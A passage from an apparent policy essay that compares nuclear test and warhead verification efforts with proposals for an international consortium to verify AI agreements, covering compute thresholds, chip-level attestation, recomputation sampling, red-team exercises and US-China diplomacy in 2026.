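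The group also had plenty of events to practice on. Its three tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and which instruments record the same way with or without a treaty. Other agencies had already located many of these earthquakes, so the experts could compare their results with independent ones. Warhead researchers, by contrast, have had only a handful of exercises and measurement campaigns, mostly with stand-ins for real warheads.

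Seismic data are also safe to share, because a recording may indicate how powerful an explosion was but does not show how the bomb was built. Scientists from dozens of countries could therefore study the same full recordings without an information barrier and find out that their centres' results differed. Rivals could also cooperate more easily, because the Soviet Union could contribute a station without showing anyone a warhead. Governments may still object to foreign instruments on their soil, but allowing them is a smaller concession than giving access to a warhead.

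These two properties of the signals probably explain more of the technical success than the group's membership does. The treaty's monitoring stations have worked for decades although the treaty has not entered into force, while its inspections have been carried out only as exercises. Part of this difference is legal, since nobody may request an inspection until the treaty enters into force. But negotiators could allow the stations to run early because a station in one country can detect an explosion in another, whereas inspectors need access to the suspected state's territory.

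The group's official standing also helped, because it reported to the body that would negotiate the treaty, and that body renewed its mandate for 20 years. The warhead partnership has no such link. In 1988, when the seismic group was as old as the partnership is now, it was still preparing its second test.

The UN's new group on warhead verification will also have an official mandate. Brazil and Norway drew inspiration from the seismic experts when they proposed it, but VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* reports that the two countries do not want it to design a specific verification regime. The seismologists could repeatedly test and correct one proposed network, while the new group will study methods for a treaty whose limits nobody has yet chosen.

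## Whether a similar partnership could prepare the verification of AI agreements

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country or company may build, but engineers have begun to work out how outsiders could check compliance with one. They call this AI verification: checking claims about how developers train or use AI models without relying on the developers' word. They are in a similar position to the warhead partnership in 2014, when it began preparing for inspections that no government had agreed to.

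Nobody appears to have proposed the partnership as a model for verifying AI agreements. Writers who want a nuclear precedent usually pick the seismic experts' group or the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods together. Both of those included the main rivals, but the partnership is the closer comparison in one respect, because it brought many governments together to do research that was not tied to a negotiation.

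### What inspectors would have to check

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other computer file. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference and can use the same chips.

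*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that would apply only to projects using thousands of chips for several months. One such rule would require developers to test how much each new model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and to address any serious risk before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would need evidence that the developer tested the same model it released and reported the results honestly.

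They would also need to know that the developer had not trained another model in secret. Baker and colleagues split this task into accounting for everything that known data centres do and finding hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The partnership similarly distinguished a correct declaration from a complete one.

An agreement could also cover training directly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Large runs are promising targets for inspection because they need chips, electricity and cooling on an industrial scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a computation threshold, but only as a proxy, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base the discussion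 on proof that a model is safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 12 days. If the developer diverted 5 percent of the chips to a secret run, the run would reach the threshold in about 231 days. Inspectors whose accounts were accurate only to within 5 percent could therefore miss a prohibited run completed in under eight months.

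Plutonium accounts have a similar problem, since a small percentage error can equal the plutonium in several warheads. Computing time is easier to account for in one way, because nobody can store it. Inspectors would therefore not have to reconstruct decades of production, although any model trained before the agreement would still exist.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. If developers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then two years after the agreement was signed, a training run just under the threshold would produce a model that originally required nearly four times as much computation. Daley adds that some newer models gain abilities by doing more computation during inference, which a threshold for training would not cover.

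Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort:

| Example agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share specialised chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
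| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres depends on engineers building verification hardware to install in them, and a separate data centre that rival states have checked and can use for confidential tests. Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that militaries would use the same technology, which makes their estimate more credible. But like the partnership's 2017 judgement on warheads, it is a forecast about work that engineers have not yet done.

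### Methods that are still unproven

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start these fairly quickly, but nobody knows how many violations they would reveal, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The other three are security features inside chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, though their working paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

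The security features closest to ordinary use are known as confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted in a protected area and issues a signed statement about which software it is running. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. Anyone who uses the signed statement also has to trust the chip's designer and whoever holds the keys. China would therefore have to trust an American company if the chips came from Nvidia.

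In recomputation, inspectors take a random sample of recorded inputs and outputs and run them again on a computer they trust, so they do not have to rely on the chip's own statement. If a developer secretly answers 1 percent of requests with a different model, rerunning 300 requests gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Sampling is much easier here than in a warhead plant because inspectors can test thousands of answers without opening any containers.

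But the same model can give different answers to the same question, partly because adding numbers in a different order on a chip changes the rounding. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, mentions a prototype meant to solve this problem. Sampling also misses anything the developer never recorded. A developer who hides a training run on chips declared for inference could pass every recomputation test, so inspectors would have to account for the rest of the chips' time as well.

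Zero-knowledge proofs, which warhead researchers also study, could show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Generating the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answer, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the last two years. Power sensors are cheaper and reveal less about the developer's methods, but engineers still need to work out how much power an honest workload should use. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the methods are not ready for use at scale.

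A more basic doubt is whether AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a good reason not to start with rules about dangerous behaviour, but it matters less for rules about which model a chip is running or how much electricity a data centre uses, because inspectors would have something to measure.

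### What exists in late 2026

Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), estimates that about 15 engineers work full time on AI verification and that funders have spent less than £15 million on it so far. He runs Amodo, a British company that develops AI verification tools, so he has an interest in more funding. If he is right, the whole world has spent no more on AI verification than Britain spends on arms control verification research in about five to seven years.

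Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two small pilots now under way. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded red team is hired to defeat. The red team has the final say over the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that gave this work political support. Milton quotes its claim that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow progress across the industry. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools. A research-only consortium would answer that request fairly directly, but the signatories cannot commit their employers to joining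 one.

The nearest thing to a working partnership is a network of national institutes that test AI models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). The network held joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. The February exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third covered AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks, and included tests on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

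These exercises help the institutes measure models in the same way, as inspectors would have to if an agreement required tests before release. They do not show whether a developer has handed over the right model. China is not a member of the network, and the AI Security Institute's list of participants in the third exercise does not include the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and shifted its mandate towards the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom now coordinates the network.

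In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the panel will publish an annual assessment of existing research, so its task does not include running experiments. It could still give a consortium's results a wide audience, since its members come from many countries that have no AI institute.

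Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

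Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is one of the hardest promises to check, given the low score Harack and colleagues gave agreements on AI-enabled weapons. The public accounts do not mention verification, and it is unclear whether officials exchanged testing methods. At the same summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

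### What a consortium could do before any agreement

A consortium could train people, who seem to be what the field lacks most. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a research community held back by a lack of talent, money and coordination, and calls for help from arms control veterans and people who know China's AI industry. A government that joined an AI agreement would need people with the kind of practice officials got from the warhead partnership's exercises.

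Agreed terms would help too. Negotiators would have to define a training run, for example, and decide whether ten smaller runs that build on one another count as one. They would also have to settle which chips an agreement covers and when a modified model counts as new and needs fresh tests. A developer could exploit differences between two governments' definitions. Engineers can work through such cases before negotiators have a national position to defend, much as the partnership wrote its list of agreed terms and principles in Phase I.

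AI researchers also have better stand-ins than warhead researchers. Unlike the decoy at Jülich, an open model, whose weights anyone can download, is an actual example of what inspectors would examine, and it runs on real chips. If inspectors can tell an open model from a slightly altered copy on one rack, the result applies directly to a secret model of similar design on the same rack. No treaty forbids showing an open model to a Chinese or Kenyan engineer, though American export rules would still restrict the chips.

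Such a test would differ from a real inspection mainly in scale. The largest models need several terabytes of memory for their weights, more than current confidential computing can practically handle, and a training run may occupy thousands of chips. A power sensor that can detect training on eight chips may not detect it in a building where thousands of chips do different jobs at once. Small tests could expose bad methods early, but a method that passed would still need a trial at a working data centre.

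Having verification tools ready can give negotiators more options. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley cites their failure to agree in arguing that how much doubt a government will accept is a political decision, not a technical one. He also recommends joint testing before treaty positions harden, so that negotiators can argue over measured error rates instead of guesses. For AI, I would say more cautiously that good measurements can remove some bad arguments from a negotiation, but the two governments would still have to want a deal.

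### Rivals, sponsors and companies

The warhead partnership lost Russia and China after three years, and an AI consortium could also become a group of American allies, as the network of testing institutes already appears to be. Research cannot remove one reason Daley gives for why a rival might refuse: a state that expects a lasting lead in AI gains little from an agreement that gives others warning.

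But an AI consortium would need to include fewer rivals than a nuclear one. The United States and China develop most of the leading models, so Russia's absence would matter much less than it does for warheads. The two governments have also agreed to discuss testing, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors published on 24 November, goes further and examines what the two countries could verify together. Such collaborations do not involve the countries' security agencies, but the scholars could start the technical work while officials decide whether to join.

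A consortium that depends on one sponsor is also fragile, as doubts about the American role in the warhead partnership show. The vote on the UN panel shows that American policy on AI has shifted too. The sums are small enough for several governments to share the cost. Milton thinks a £10 million project would put Britain at the front of the field. If five sponsors each paid £2 million a year, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth.

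Other governments seem willing to contribute. In October the United Kingdom and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations of AI models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests Australia as a provider of verification. But money would not replace everything the United States could withdraw, because American companies design most of the chips and own many of the models that inspectors would want to check.

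Private ownership would create a difficulty the warhead partnership never had. Governments own their warheads and can order their laboratories to host exercises, but companies own the AI models and most of the data centres, and each has secrets to protect from competitors as well as from foreign states. A consortium of foreign ministries could write careful procedures that no company would allow in its buildings.

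Companies have reasons to cooperate. A customer may want proof that it is getting the model it paid for, and a developer may want to know if an employee has tampered with one. Anthropic, an American developer, has promised a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights. It has also taken part in a demonstration with the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack argues that the parties could apply the approach at scale today. The demonstration is good evidence that a company will cooperate on a narrow test it helped to design, but weaker evidence that it would accept an inspector it had not chosen. Governments would eventually have to require companies by law to accept such inspectors.

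### Speed and delay

The warhead partnership's pace would be far too slow for AI. According to Milton, Anthropic and OpenAI both think they are close to AI systems that can build their successors. If they are right, a consortium that reported in 2036 would be too late to be useful.

Digital tests can be quicker than the exercises at Jülich because a test on a rack of chips can be repeated overnight with a different way of cheating each time. The network of institutes completed three joint exercises in about eight months. Daley calls the seismic group an imperfect model because it took two decades, and he wants short cycles that participants can revise as the technology changes.

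The hardware will take longer, because engineers still have to design network taps and tamper-proof enclosures that both sides trust, then manufacture them and install them in working data centres. A consortium could shorten the work by agreeing early on what these devices should do, but the five years that Harack and colleagues assumed may be realistic for the hardware.

Egypt has complained that research on verifying warhead dismantlement gives governments a pretext for delay, and the same could be true of AI. A government could point to the consortium whenever someone asked it to limit its own developers. Opponents of an agreement could also cite each failed test as evidence that verification is impossible. Daley expects some of them to present political objections as engineering requirements.

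Much can happen without new tools. Milton, who would gain from a larger market for verification, concedes that the United States or even a single American developer could slow AI progress considerably by acting alone. Whistleblower protection does not depend on new hardware either. A consortium could make it harder to use missing tools as an excuse by publishing a yearly list of the claims inspectors can already check and the ones they cannot. Better and cheaper tools might also make governments readier to commit. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) judged states less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI risks a lower priority.

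Russia's argument about warheads, that verification rules should be negotiated as part of the agreement, is harder to dismiss. Amodo acknowledges that some of its tools would serve many agreements while others could verify only one claim, and it asks governments and companies which claims matter most. Until they answer, a consortium should work on the tools with the widest use, such as those that prove which model a chip is running.

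### Members and money

The United States and China are the two members that matter most, but waiting for both governments to join might mean the partnership never starts. A workable compromise would let universities, companies and national institutes join in their own right and keep seats open for both governments. Engineers from both countries should work on the tests from the first month. If American or allied engineers chose the methods and invited China later, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a hidden weakness in the equipment.

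Governments should decide which claims to study, because they would be the parties to an agreement. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers should join the technical groups, where they can warn that a sensor would interrupt a data centre or expose a customer's data. They should not control the test plan. Lucid leaves that to the red team, which is a good arrangement to copy.

Unlike the warhead partnership, an AI consortium should have its secretariat and main funder in different countries, and its sponsors should commit support for the full first two years. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead the network's tests in 2025, so either could run the technical work. In 2027, Geneva will host an AI summit and the United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency. Either would be a good occasion to launch the consortium or present its first results.

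American export controls complicate the choice of equipment. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy, under licence, and that in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Chinese engineers might therefore be unable to log in to a shared testbed abroad. The consortium could avoid this problem by setting up matching racks of H200s in two or more countries and exchanging the data. Amodo already uses H200s. China is also building its own chips and has ordered few H200s, so the members would need to repeat the tests on Chinese hardware. Sensors and network taps outside the chip would probably be easier to transfer to Chinese hardware than features built into the chip.

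### What to test first, and what to keep secret

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which people try to evade a verification system, and a consortium should start with these. The claims below come from Amodo, while the order and timing are only one possible plan:

| Months | Claim to check | Stand-in | How the red team would cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
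| 1–6 | A rack is running a particular model | An open model on one rack | Replace it with a slightly altered copy |
| 7–12 | Chips are doing inference and not training | Open models on several racks | Hide a training run among ordinary requests |
| 13–18 | A training run uses the agreed code and data | A small model trained on public data | Add undeclared data or extra computation |
| 19–24 | The same three claims, in a second country and on different chips | The same models | Use methods that the second team has not seen |

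Proving which model is running comes first on the list because *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as achievable with current methods and commercially useful. The list should not include the search for hidden data centres, because that relies heavily on satellites and intelligence, which governments are unlikely to share with such a partnership.

Open models and public data would let the members publish most of their work, including code, equipment designs and failed tests. The red team's methods of cheating are harder to publish, because a detailed account would help a real violator. Daley suggests that a trusted panel could keep those methods private and publish its conclusions with the range of uncertainty. The panel would need members from both sides, or one government would have to trust the other's claims about how well the equipment works.

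Inspectors may also need to keep their test questions secret. Questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees them in advance can train the model to pass. The consortium could practise with harmless questions that only the inspecting team knows. It should also measure what the monitoring reveals. One team could receive only the verification data and try to work out the size of the cluster, the training schedule or the times when chips fail. Daley thinks this matters because a government will worry about what rivals could infer from stored data with better AI later.

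The programme should exclude verification devices that can also enforce the rules, for example by shutting chips down. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, particularly if the same device does both. A research group doesn't need such a device, and testing one would give governments and companies a reason not to take part.

### What would count as success within two years

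Error rates would measure the partnership's progress better than the number of meetings or working papers, neither of which shows that an inspection works. Suppose the red team tries 60 times to pass off an altered model, and the system catches every attempt. A system that missed 5 percent of such attempts would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing that. The figure would apply only to the kinds of cheating the red team tried, but nobody has a comparable one for a warhead inspection. The members should test as many honest workloads as dishonest ones, because a system that often flags honest work as cheating would be useless in a crisis.

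Teams in different countries should also reach the same conclusion from the same data. Disagreement between American and Chinese teams in the first year would be useful, as it was for the seismic experts in 1991, if the teams could explain it by the second year.

The most convincing result would be a real use. For example, a developer could let the consortium confirm that a model on sale is the one an independent institute tested, without revealing either party's secrets to the other. This would move the method from laboratory tests to commercial use, though it would verify only one model.

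The project should also count as a failure if neither American nor Chinese engineers have taken part after two years. The members should then stop calling it preparation for an agreement between rivals. They could give the useful tools to the network of national institutes, where allies would still benefit from them, and end the rest of the project.
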